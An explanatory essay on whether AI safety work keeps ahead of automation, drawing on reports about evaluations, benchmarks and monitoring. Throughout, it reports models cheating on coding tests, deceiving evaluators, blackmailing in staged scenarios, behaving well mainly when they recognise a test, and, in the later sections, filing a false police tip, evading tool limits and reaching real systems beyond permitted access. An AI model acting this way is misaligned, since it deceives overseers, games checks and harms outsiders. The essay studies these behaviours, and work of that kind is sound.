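# The moving-target argument: do AI safety tasks always stay ahead of automation?

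## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that tries to find, understand and prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about how long it will need human workers. The moving-target argument holds that safety work keeps shifting to the most capable AI systems, so each advance creates new problems for people to work on that existing AI tools can't yet handle. The opposing view is that the tools improve along with the systems they study, and that AI will take over each new problem sooner than the last, until people have little left to do.

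Reading agent transcripts is a good example of how such work comes about. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by itself. It runs a command, uses the result to choose what to try next, and continues, sometimes for hours. This leaves a transcript, a record of every step, which somebody has to read to find out what happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described one batch in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. It gave nine models 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words.

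The scores showed only which exercises each model had solved. Staff who read a sample of the failures found that one model had given up on an exercise in a letter that began "My dearest friend". Another had often not tried. About 30% of its transcripts ran to some 800 messages, nearly all of them versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", so the institute couldn't say whether that model was able to do the exercises. Hardly anyone needed this kind of reading in 2019, when a leading test asked models whether a sentence was grammatical, because such an answer has no intermediate steps to read.

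AI tools already do part of the job. The institute had a second language model label some of the messages. The research group Transluce built Docent, which it says in *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* speeds up the analysis of transcripts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tools because reading by hand has become so hard, but adds that they work best when people check them. There are now far more transcripts than any team could read. In 2026 Anthropic widened a search for signs of unintended internet access to roughly 481 million transcripts, after an earlier search by AI agents had missed some.

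Both sides can cite this case as evidence. A gain in capability created a task, which people did first. AI now does much of the reading, and people still check the AI.

### Tasks, jobs and automation

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, so the group changes with every major release. A safety task is a piece of work meant to find, understand, prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as testing a model for deception.

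A job consists of many tasks, and AI can automate one of them without taking over the whole job. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the example of radiologists in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. AI has become good at reading scans, but Todd says radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images and the rest on patients, colleagues and faulty machines. Faster image reading raises their output by perhaps 20% or 30%, and hospitals employ more radiologists than before.

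In this debate, automation means that AI does a task in place of people at a quality its users accept. A tool that flags suspicious passages for a person to review only assists. Much of what people call automated safety research is assistance, or close to it. Anthropic's agents design tests and run open-ended investigations of new models, yet Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* places them at the lowest of four levels of automation, where people write the procedure and AI carries out parts of it.

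Economists distinguish two effects of automation on human work. Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over existing tasks. Reinstatement is the gain when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Todd's history of the cash machine includes both. The machines took over counting money, so each branch needed about half as many tellers. Those who stayed talked to customers about mortgages and sorted out problems. Branches had also become cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and the number of tellers rose for another twenty years. Since lower costs led to the extra branches, new tasks explain at most part of that rise. Teller employment fell when customers began to bank by phone and stopped visiting branches.

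According to the moving-target argument, reinstatement will keep up with displacement in AI safety. Whether it does depends on the task creation rate, which is the number of new safety tasks that appear in a given period, and the automation lag, which is the time between a task's appearance and its automation. As an invented example, if twelve new tasks appear each year and each is automated after two years, people have about 24 tasks to do at any time. If the lag falls to one month, they have about one. If the creation rate also rises to 288 a year, they have about 24 again.

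### The moving-target argument

The argument has no canonical statement. Its parts lie scattered across interviews, progress reports and forum posts, and put together they run as follows.

1. What counts as safety work depends on the most capable systems in existence.
2. Each gain in capability creates new safety tasks.
3. The AI tools of that moment do these tasks badly.
4. People can do them.
5. Capability keeps rising.

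Therefore people always have safety work to do.

Jan Leike has come closest to saying all this in one place. In 2023 he co-led a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he said he expected AI to take over alignment research one type of task at a time while people "focus more and more on the tasks that we are not offloading". When Filan asked whether he would still have a job at the end of this, Leike said he would be excited to be replaced, but he thought it more typical for AI to take over 99% of the work, or even 99.9%, and for people to do the rest. He also thought that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, would bring many problems that today's systems don't pose. But he was explaining a plan to automate the field, so he shouldn't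 be counted as a champion of the argument.

Other writers supply only individual premises. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) supports premises 1 and 2, which link capability to new work. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Its original measure used tasks that had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and METR had to build new ones as the agents improved. New misbehaviour can also create work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls the first models that companies trained heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the tests for its own code, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived its evaluators. The training that made these models more capable also produced new behaviour for safety researchers to explain.

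On premise 5, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that capabilities were still improving exponentially in early 2026, and that alignment was improving too, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

Premise 4 usually goes unstated, but the argument depends heavily on it. A task that AI does badly may be one that people can't do either. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes humans as "slow, and scarce, and (relative to advanced AIs) dumb". In a talk on the same subject, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he sees a real risk that people can't do the safety work themselves. Leike raised a related worry in 2023, that once AI does the work of millions of researchers, nobody will be able to look at all of it. If premise 4 fails, the target keeps moving and people can no longer follow it, which would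 be much worse than safety researchers losing their jobs.

Premises 3 and 5 are also in tension. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that if the exponential trend continues, AI will within a few years be "better than humans at essentially everything". If "everything" includes new safety tasks, then as capability rises (premise 5), AI tools will eventually stop doing those tasks badly, which would make premise 3 false. A defender of the argument could either name a kind of safety task that stays beyond AI however capable it becomes, or drop the word "always" and claim only that people will have work up to some level of capability.

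The word is too strong even below that level. If a new frontier model appears every six months and AI takes over the tasks it creates within two months, people would have work for at most two months after each release and then none until the next.

### The counterargument

The case on the other side is shorter.

1. The gain in capability that creates a safety task also improves the tools for doing it.
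2. General-purpose AI, which people can turn to many kinds of task, needs no rebuilding for each new one.

Therefore the automation lag shrinks, and the human share of safety work shrinks with it.

In its general form, this argument is about all work and doesn't single out safety. Ojha summarises Amodei's version in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. Powerful machines of the past left gaps for people, who loaded them, supervised them and dealt with the exceptions. With AI, the gaps don't stay open for long, because each round of use reveals where the models fail, and developers train the next models on those failures.

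The nearest equivalent for safety work is *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, an April 2025 post by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. Hobbhahn wants safety procedures that produce better results the same day a developer plugs in any new model, much as AI coding tools improve whenever a new model comes out. He also expects almost all of today's preparatory work to be "bitter-lessoned" once AI matches top human researchers. The phrase refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods that experts craft by hand.

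But Hobbhahn expects some tasks to be automated before others. He thought it was already feasible to automate much of the work of following procedures that people have designed, but he was far more sceptical about automating research itself, including the ideas. He expects AI to take over much of the technical work on tests before it helps much with threat modelling, which means working out how an AI system might come to do harm. Although he wants to automate as much as possible, he expects researchers to move on to choosing projects and judging the results as AI begins to run whole projects, which is an example of reinstatement.

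The counterargument also has an unstated premise, that new tasks don't multiply fast enough to make up for the shorter lag. Its conclusion is about the share of the work people do, whereas the moving-target argument is about whether any work remains for them, so both can be right. If AI does 99.9% of the tasks in a research project, to use Leike's figures, people do one in a thousand, and the same staff can get through roughly a thousand times as much research while working as much as before.

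The two sides' only real disagreement is about whether the share of work left to humans falls to zero. That can matter enormously, as Todd explained to Qureshi using an economic model by the research group Epoch AI. In the model, if AI comes to do all economically important tasks, wages rise about tenfold, then start to crash some years later. If automation stops at 99%, wages keep rising and everyone works on the last 1%. Todd doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

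### Who needs an answer

People choosing a career need to compare the automation lag with the time it takes to learn the work. Training for two years to do a task isn't worthwhile if AI takes it over in one, unless the skill carries over to later work. The forum post *Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical ...* assumes that someone can build an AI that does alignment research safely and well enough to make human efforts obsolete. It argues that if such a system arrived tomorrow, there would be little point in running this summer's training programme for new researchers, and the few jobs managing fleets of AI researchers probably shouldn't go to beginners.

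Todd's advice is less drastic, since nobody knows when an automated AI researcher will arrive. It might be within a couple of years, in the early 2030s, or only after a plateau lasting decades. Todd thinks younger people should generally plan for a scenario somewhat slower than the fastest, because they can still multiply their ability to help, while people with established careers can concentrate on the next few years.

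Funders face the same choice with larger sums. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research by how easily AI can take it over. In March 2026 he forecast that work with a clear specification, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, would be almost fully automated within six to twelve months, while turning a vague worry about deception into a precise question would still depend on human judgement for at least eighteen months. He therefore wants the field to stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas and to spend heavily on researchers with good judgement. Africa in effect accepts the moving-target argument for some kinds of task and for a limited time, which is more useful to a grantmaker than either argument without such limits.

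The argument matters most to laboratories that plan to hand safety research to AI. They hope to build automated alignment researchers, which are agents that propose, run and assess alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which these agents receive primary responsibility once they "outperform humans at all relevant alignment tasks". If the moving-target argument is right, the list of relevant tasks keeps growing, and agents that meet the condition may no longer meet it a few months later. Carlsmith distinguishes two milestones. At the first, an AI can do every part of alignment research as well as the best human experts but may still need people to supervise it. The second, "hand-off", comes later, when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

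Automating safety work too late or too early could be very harmful. Carlsmith calls it "a recipe for disaster" if AI massively speeds up the development of new capabilities while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans, unless the problem needs little work. A laboratory that hands safety work to AI too early may come to believe that a dangerous system is safe. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, this could happen even if no agent is deliberately sabotaging the research.

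## What it means for a safety task to be at the frontier

The first premise of the moving-target argument is that safety work concerns the most capable AI systems. More loosely, safety work happens "at the frontier", which can mean that a task concerns a frontier model, that it is new, or that it is too hard for current AI tools. Only the last meaning gives people a reason to expect to keep the work.

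### Three meanings that come apart

A safety task can involve a frontier model, even the most capable one in the world, without being new or hard to automate. Suppose a company releases a new model and somebody has to measure how much it flatters its users. The tester asks a few thousand questions twice, once neutrally and once with a hint of what the user believes, and counts how often the model changes its answer to agree. Researchers ran tests like this on much weaker chatbots years ago, and a script can ask the questions while a second model counts the changed answers.

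Extracting information that a model has but doesn't output is almost the opposite case. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated the problem with an example. Developers train a model to predict what their cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to pictures they like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has information that would expose the tampering, and the developers need a way to obtain it. The example was hypothetical, so the problem didn't concern any frontier model of 2021, and after five years it is no longer new.

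Getting an AI to report what it knows is still hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that reads weather reports listing temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers also want to ask about sunshine, which the reports leave out, so they can't check those answers directly during training. One possible AI always gives its own best guess, while another gives whatever answer an evaluator would mark as correct. Both get full marks as long as the evaluators make no mistakes, and the difference shows only later, when the evaluators can be fooled.

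Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that looks only at behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even with perfect feedback. The proof doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, or methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. The theorem applies to human researchers as much as to AI ones, so this kind of difficulty gives people no advantage over AI.

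Some hard tasks don't need the newest models. In 2026 Anthropic researchers got open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to judge whether they had lied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, training raised the models' score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but the trained detectors reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Larger models that were only prompted, with no special training, often did better than the trained detectors. So although the task is hard, the best available tool was often a larger general-purpose model, as we would expect if the counterargument were right.

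A new task can also be within AI's reach. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for unintended internet access was new in 2026, yet AI agents did an early round of it.

The numbered version of the argument separates these meanings in its first three premises. The shorter version, "safety work is at the frontier, so AI can't do it yet", goes from a claim about which systems the work concerns to a claim about how hard the work is. To connect the two, a defender needs evidence of how much of the work on a new model is new, and how much of that new work the tools of the time can't do. Every standard test that a company reruns on its latest model counts against the argument.

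### Carlsmith's frontier and safety range

The first meaning of "frontier" comes from a simple picture of AI safety that Carlsmith drew in March 2025, which places AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built. The developer's safety range extends up to the most powerful system it can build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within that range. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* returns to the same picture. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, but he says in that paper that he speaks only for himself.

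Safety progress extends the range of capabilities that can be developed safely, risk evaluation identifies where the danger begins, and capability restraint holds the frontier back. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight to find it with (risk evaluation), and they must be able to stand still until the slime has melted (capability restraint).

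Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, developers use capable AI to build more capable AI, which raises the capability frontier. In the safety loop, they use AI they can already run safely to learn how to handle stronger AI, which extends the safe range.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's frontier is at 10 and its safety range ends at 8. It needs to learn how to make systems between 8 and 10 safe. A year later the frontier is at 15 and the range ends at 13. The target has moved, because the gap is as wide as before but now covers systems that didn't exist a year earlier. But the numbers don't show whether people or AI extended the range from 8 to 13, and Carlsmith wants AI to do much of that work. A developer could have a gap like this for decades while employing hardly any human safety researchers.

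In this picture, each developer also has its own frontier. A company three years behind the leaders can still build something it doesn't know how to make safe, and its safety staff will then have urgent work even though the system is far from the most capable in existence. Carlsmith lists other complications that he leaves out, including that capability has many dimensions, that risk comes in degrees, and that a developer able to build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way of doing it. Because of that last possibility, someone still has to check for mistakes even when a system is well inside the safety range.

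### Safety work on other systems

Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A bank that uses a two-year-old model for customer service still has to stop it from leaking account details, and the possible harm depends on the number of customers as well as on the model's abilities. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have copies of it, so its flaws may need attention long after better models appear.

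*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) estimates how much safety research depends on frontier models, using 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model scored how far the central result of each depended on frontier capability. Of the 477 that received a score, only 13, or 2.7%, needed it. In another 32.9%, more capable models strengthened the work, but the main finding or method also worked with weaker ones. The remaining 64.4% used weaker models or none. For example, a 2024 paper on defending models against unforeseen failures used only Llama-2-7B-chat and two specialised models. A 2022 paper on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, consisted mainly of definitions and proofs.

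Reliance on frontier models varies a lot between kinds of research. None of the 43 theory papers needed a frontier model or gained much from one, and the same was true of 86.5% of interpretability work, which studies what happens inside a model. Most work on tests and benchmarks gained from stronger models. Control and monitoring, where researchers design ways to supervise a model they don't trust, had the largest share of work that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%. Such a scheme is difficult to test on a model too weak to get around it. Among the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3% needed a frontier model, which is above average but still far less than Anthropic's 2023 view that safety research on frontier systems is "necessary" would suggest.

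These figures are rough. The author had checked only ten of the scores by hand and agreed with five, although the other five differed by only one step and none involved the frontier-dependent category. The collection also leaves out unpublished work at the leading companies, where frontier models probably matter most.

A bigger problem for premise 1 is that a model can count as "non-frontier" while being only slightly behind. The collection includes a 2025 study of whether AI agents would blackmail people in staged scenarios. It received the middle score partly because DeepSeek-R1, which the analysis counted as below the frontier, resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials. No language model from 2019 could have taken part in that experiment, so a gain in capability made the study possible, even if the researchers didn't need the latest model.

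The trend over time fits this reading. Before 2023, 88% of the work used weaker models or none. In 2023, after capable chatbots arrived, the figure was 61.3%, and it has barely changed since. The share that strictly needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. For most purposes, researchers seem to have needed only a certain level of capability, which ordinary models then passed.

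Lie detection followed a similar course. According to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, the wider research community could begin studying it only recently, when open-weight models became powerful enough that it made sense to ask whether they were being deceptive. The leading companies had already reported deception in their own models, but outside researchers needed models they could examine closely and afford to run.

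A more accurate premise 1 would be that much safety work depends on levels of capability that frontier models reach first. This version supports the moving-target argument less than the original does, because people studying a problem in last year's models can use this year's more capable models as tools.

### When the claim is true by definition

A defender of the argument could reply that rerunning old tests or patching a bank's chatbot isn't really safety research. This may be partly right, since mature fields do hand routine work to engineers. But if a task stops counting as safety research as soon as AI can do it, then people do all safety research by definition. That would be true whether the field employed ten thousand people or three, so nobody could refute the argument in this form or learn anything from it about jobs.

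The word "intelligence" has had a similar history. People tend to stop calling something intelligence once machines can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler writes in *CV*, a page about his career, that in about 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. He wrote this to correct a common misquotation, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

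The misquotation is closer to the case of AI safety, because it concerns the boundaries of a research field. O'Toole (2024), in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, traces the misquotation to a 1979 book by Douglas Hofstadter, and found a similar remark from 1971 that described AI as a collective name for problems that people don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. O'Toole gives the example of software for symbolic mathematics, such as factorising polynomials, which was once a goal of AI research. When it worked, computer scientists began to treat it as part of algorithm design, but the new label didn't change how much algebra was left for people to do.

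Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, observes that the denial that a machine is thinking always comes after the machine has succeeded. He quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, a chorus of critics would say "but that's not thinking". AI safety researchers can avoid this problem by writing down which tasks count before anyone knows whether AI will be able to do them. Supporters of the counterargument should likewise say in advance what quality users would accept, because otherwise they could call a task automated as soon as AI produces something that looks like the right result.

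### A version that could turn out false

With those two rules in place, the moving-target argument can make a prediction:

> Every frontier model released before 2030 will create safety tasks that nobody had to do before, and a year after its release people will still be doing at least half of them to an acceptable standard.

To test this, someone would have to list the new tasks soon after each release and set a standard for each one. The date, the one-year delay and the threshold of half are arbitrary.

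The prediction fails if a new model needs only the tests that its predecessors needed, or if AI takes over most of the new tasks within the year. It also fails if most of the new tasks remain unsolved for years, as eliciting latent knowledge has despite five years of research.

Even if the prediction comes true, it leaves open how many people the field will need. If a release creates six tasks and AI takes over three, the other three might occupy a hundred researchers or only two.

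## Whether gains in capability create new safety tasks

That prediction holds only if new tasks keep appearing, and according to premise 2, every gain in capability creates new ones. This could happen in at least four ways. A more capable model may start to do something that earlier models couldn't. It may score so well on an existing test that the test no longer measures anything. People may trust it with more access to the outside world, where a familiar fault does more harm. Or its output may become too hard for people to read.

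Some of the resulting work is just more of an old task. Testing the next model is not a new task if the staff who tested the last one can follow the same instructions, even if they need more time or a bigger budget. A task is new if somebody first has to work out what to look for or how to look for it. The difference matters for jobs because Africa expects AI to take over clearly specified work first.

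### Models that recognise a test

Testers of early chatbots had no reason to check for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, in which case the developer learns little about how it will treat customers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often remarked during some tests that it might be in a test, and it did so more as training went on. When researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that represented being tested, misbehaviour rose moderately, so some of the model's good behaviour had probably depended on recognising the test.

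Anthropic tried to remove the cause in Claude Opus 4.5, which followed two months later. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the company traced much of the awareness to one dataset and took it out. According to the model's system card, the document that accompanies its release, the developers only removed material from training and added nothing to discourage awareness directly. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, the new model never trained on staged scenes that offered it a chance to do something terrible, as many of the tests do.

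Leike says the finished Opus 4.5 was "a lot less eval aware". But according to the system card, an early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, then the rate rose during training and ended up about the same. Anthropic suspects that a different part of the training caused the rise. That part taught the model to consider why a user might be asking for something, and one possible reason is that the user is testing it.

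The effect on behaviour does seem to have shrunk since Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the internal patterns in Opus 4.5 increased misbehaviour only slightly, and suppressing randomly chosen patterns had a similar though weaker effect. Leike's description fits this result better than it fits the number of times the model mentioned tests. The comparison between the two models is still rough, because Anthropic used somewhat different patterns and tests for each.

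Dealing with evaluation awareness was a new task. Researchers had to think of looking inside the model, choose which patterns to suppress, and work out which training data caused the awareness. Evaluation awareness also made some older tests less reliable. Scenarios in which a model can blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down produce especially high awareness, so Anthropic stopped using them as its main evidence about that kind of risk.

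But the task was new only the first time, and by Opus 4.5 Anthropic was already repeating experiments it had designed for Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026 the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. The increase gave researchers more work, but they already knew how to do most of it.

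Other new behaviour needs a definition before anyone can test for it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act on their behalf. The case studies were meant to turn abstract worries into concrete examples that developers could measure. Defining each behaviour and building a test for it is also a new task, though a narrow one, and once the test exists, running it on the next model will be routine.

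### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative when every model scores near the top. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI gave the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions (Gleave, 2025). The first models tested on it did little better than guessing, but by the time of his talk in November 2025, he said, the latest models scored 90% or more. When this happens to a test of dangerous abilities, a developer can no longer use it to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

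By July 2026, AI models were scoring near the top of many hacking tests. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, described "a crisis in benchmarking" in the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He said that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training their models on the test. Cisco had just built its own internal benchmark because it had no better way to measure what its new security models could do.

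Harder tests can be very expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. At those prices, thirty flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million.

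One frontier company told Canal not to worry, since its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. If so, the gain in capability that made the old test obsolete would also supply material for a new one, which would support the counterargument. But flaws that a model has found itself are a poor test of that model, because it has already shown it can find them.

Replacing a test that has become too easy is mostly an old task. METR was already writing longer tasks as agents improved, and people have long written harder exams for stronger candidates. The price is new, and so is the need to buy secret software flaws, but the test designer's aim hasn't changed. Some of the work is maintenance. After publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its check for unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The new check caught three unintended solutions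 that the first had missed, and the model's score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Evaluators had other complaints that have little to do with capability. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Often they share a single connection to the model with other evaluators and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A company could fix these problems by giving evaluators more time and a better connection, so the problems aren't evidence for premise 2.

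Marius Hobbhahn went further, arguing that outside testers should examine models during training, because a clever misaligned model could already do harm then or during a company's internal tests. He cited an incident from the week before the article appeared, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

### Familiar faults with more access

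On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 visit randomly selected web pages, invent example tasks and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude filled in the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" in the area at the time, although the site contained no description.

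The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. By then 81 days had passed. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that most of the behaviour was "persistence",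 in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

None of these faults was new. Chatbots have always made things up, and models had been finding shortcuts around their instructions for years. But the access made fabrication more dangerous, because an invented witness that would mislead one user in a chat window could send detectives after the wrong person if it appeared in a police file.

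The case is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already available before Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and by July 2026 it was well behind the frontier. It also had the best score of any Claude model before Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. A defender of the argument could point out that companies probably give models access to live websites because the models have become good enough to use them. But this link between capability and new safety work is indirect, and a developer can break it by withdrawing the access. Anthropic did so after the October findings, turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

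More serious incidents also took a long time to surface. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed this one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the relevant batch only in August, while preparing material for METR. In the much wider search that followed, a simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

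The UK AI Security Institute used to deliberately leave internet access on during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

Much of the work that followed these incidents was familiar. Anthropic is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, and it ran automated monitors over recent transcripts. Protecting outsiders from a safety test is a new task. When tests consisted of questions and answers, a badly designed one wasted the tester's time but affected no one else. Now somebody has to decide which outside systems a model may touch during a test, and how to stop it in time. One result is a tool, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment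 and security efforts*, that watches for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a testing environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Wider use can have the same effect as wider access, as happened with flattery. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of a model that flattered people so much that it made the news, and Gleave mentions several suicides in which a chatbot had encouraged the person. Researchers had found flattery in the laboratory long before, but it became urgent when models were having millions of conversations. They already had a way to measure it, but had much less experience protecting a vulnerable person over weeks of conversation.

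### Output that people can't read

Since late 2024 the leading models have written out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. The text could become misleading without looking any different. For instance, a model might learn to use a bulleted list for one intermediate result and a numbered list for another, then rely on that signal later, and someone who read every word could miss it.

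Anthropic checked Opus 4.5 for such hidden signals in November 2025. Researchers had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, paraphrase 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning written by an earlier version of Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing should keep the meaning but destroy most signals hidden in the layout or phrasing. They trained one copy of the basic model on the original texts and another on the paraphrases, and tested both on a mathematics competition. Both did about equally well, so Anthropic concluded that most of the useful information in the reasoning was very likely in the part that people can understand.

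This was a new kind of task, because models without written reasoning gave researchers nothing to check. It was also precautionary, since the reasoning turned out to be readable. The result covers only mathematics without tools, and the check took so many resources that Anthropic ran it on an unfinished version of the model.

People may also be unable to check text simply because there is too much of it, as is already true of agent transcripts. This helps explain an apparent disagreement between two researchers at around the same time. Leike wrote after the release of Opus 4.5 that people could still read and understand what models produce. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, thought the field had arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep models safe at scale. Both can be right if people can understand any given transcript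 but there are too many for them to read enough.

Having too few people to read AI output only creates more of an existing task. Output that no person understands would create a new one, because most current methods rely at some point on a person who can recognise a good answer, and researchers would have to find different methods. Leike compares working on this problem to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

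### Work that gains in capability remove

Better models can also reduce the amount of safety work. Barak reported in March 2026 that as models became more capable, their alignment improved on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their behaviour. He thinks the most important good news so far is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, because developers can then use models to monitor other models.

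Cheating on programming tasks shows how a gain in capability can nearly eliminate a problem. Anthropic keeps a set of difficult coding problems on which its earlier models often cheated, for instance by writing code that passed the visible tests and did nothing else. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 14% of them and Opus 4.5 on none. Progress was much smaller on tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, where the honest response is to give up. Cheating on those fell from 80% to 55%. When researchers told the models not to cheat, Opus 4.5 still cheated 35% of the time, compared with 20% for the slightly older Sonnet 4.5.

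Someone still has to run the original coding test on the next model in case the problem returns, but that takes far less effort than finding a fix. The rapid fall in blackmail similarly freed researchers to look for subtler misbehaviour in agents, so some of their new tasks came from success with the old ones rather than from gains in capability.

Barak doesn't think better alignment will leave safety researchers with less to do, because the stakes are rising too. Dishonesty, cheating and resistance to deliberate attacks all remain unsolved. He also wants the field to move beyond single conversations and learn to monitor systems made up of vast numbers of agents, which would be a new task. The April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview illustrates his point about stakes. Anthropic described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released, but also significantly more capable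 than any before it, and people were letting it work with less supervision.

A more ambitious argument that the work will eventually shrink concerns the "safety tax", the extra resources needed to make a system safe rather than just build it. The tax may be fairly low for AI about as smart as people, because such a system would struggle to build up power. The tax rises for systems somewhat smarter than people, which can do far more damage. By then, AI may also have sped up capabilities research more than safety research, where success is harder to measure. Later, researchers or their AI tools may find designs that are safe by construction and need little supervision, which would lower the tax again.

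If this is right, premise 2 eventually fails, since a system past the peak could become more powerful without creating much more safety work. But nobody has data on such systems, and the fall depends on someone discovering the safer designs. The cost of safety could also fall because AI does the work more cheaply, even while the number of tasks keeps growing. Since the peak is still ahead, the theory gives no reason to expect less work in the next few years.

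### How fast new tasks appear

The rate at which new safety tasks appear is unknown. Nobody has published a list of safety tasks with the date each first appeared, and the obvious substitutes for such a list are unreliable.

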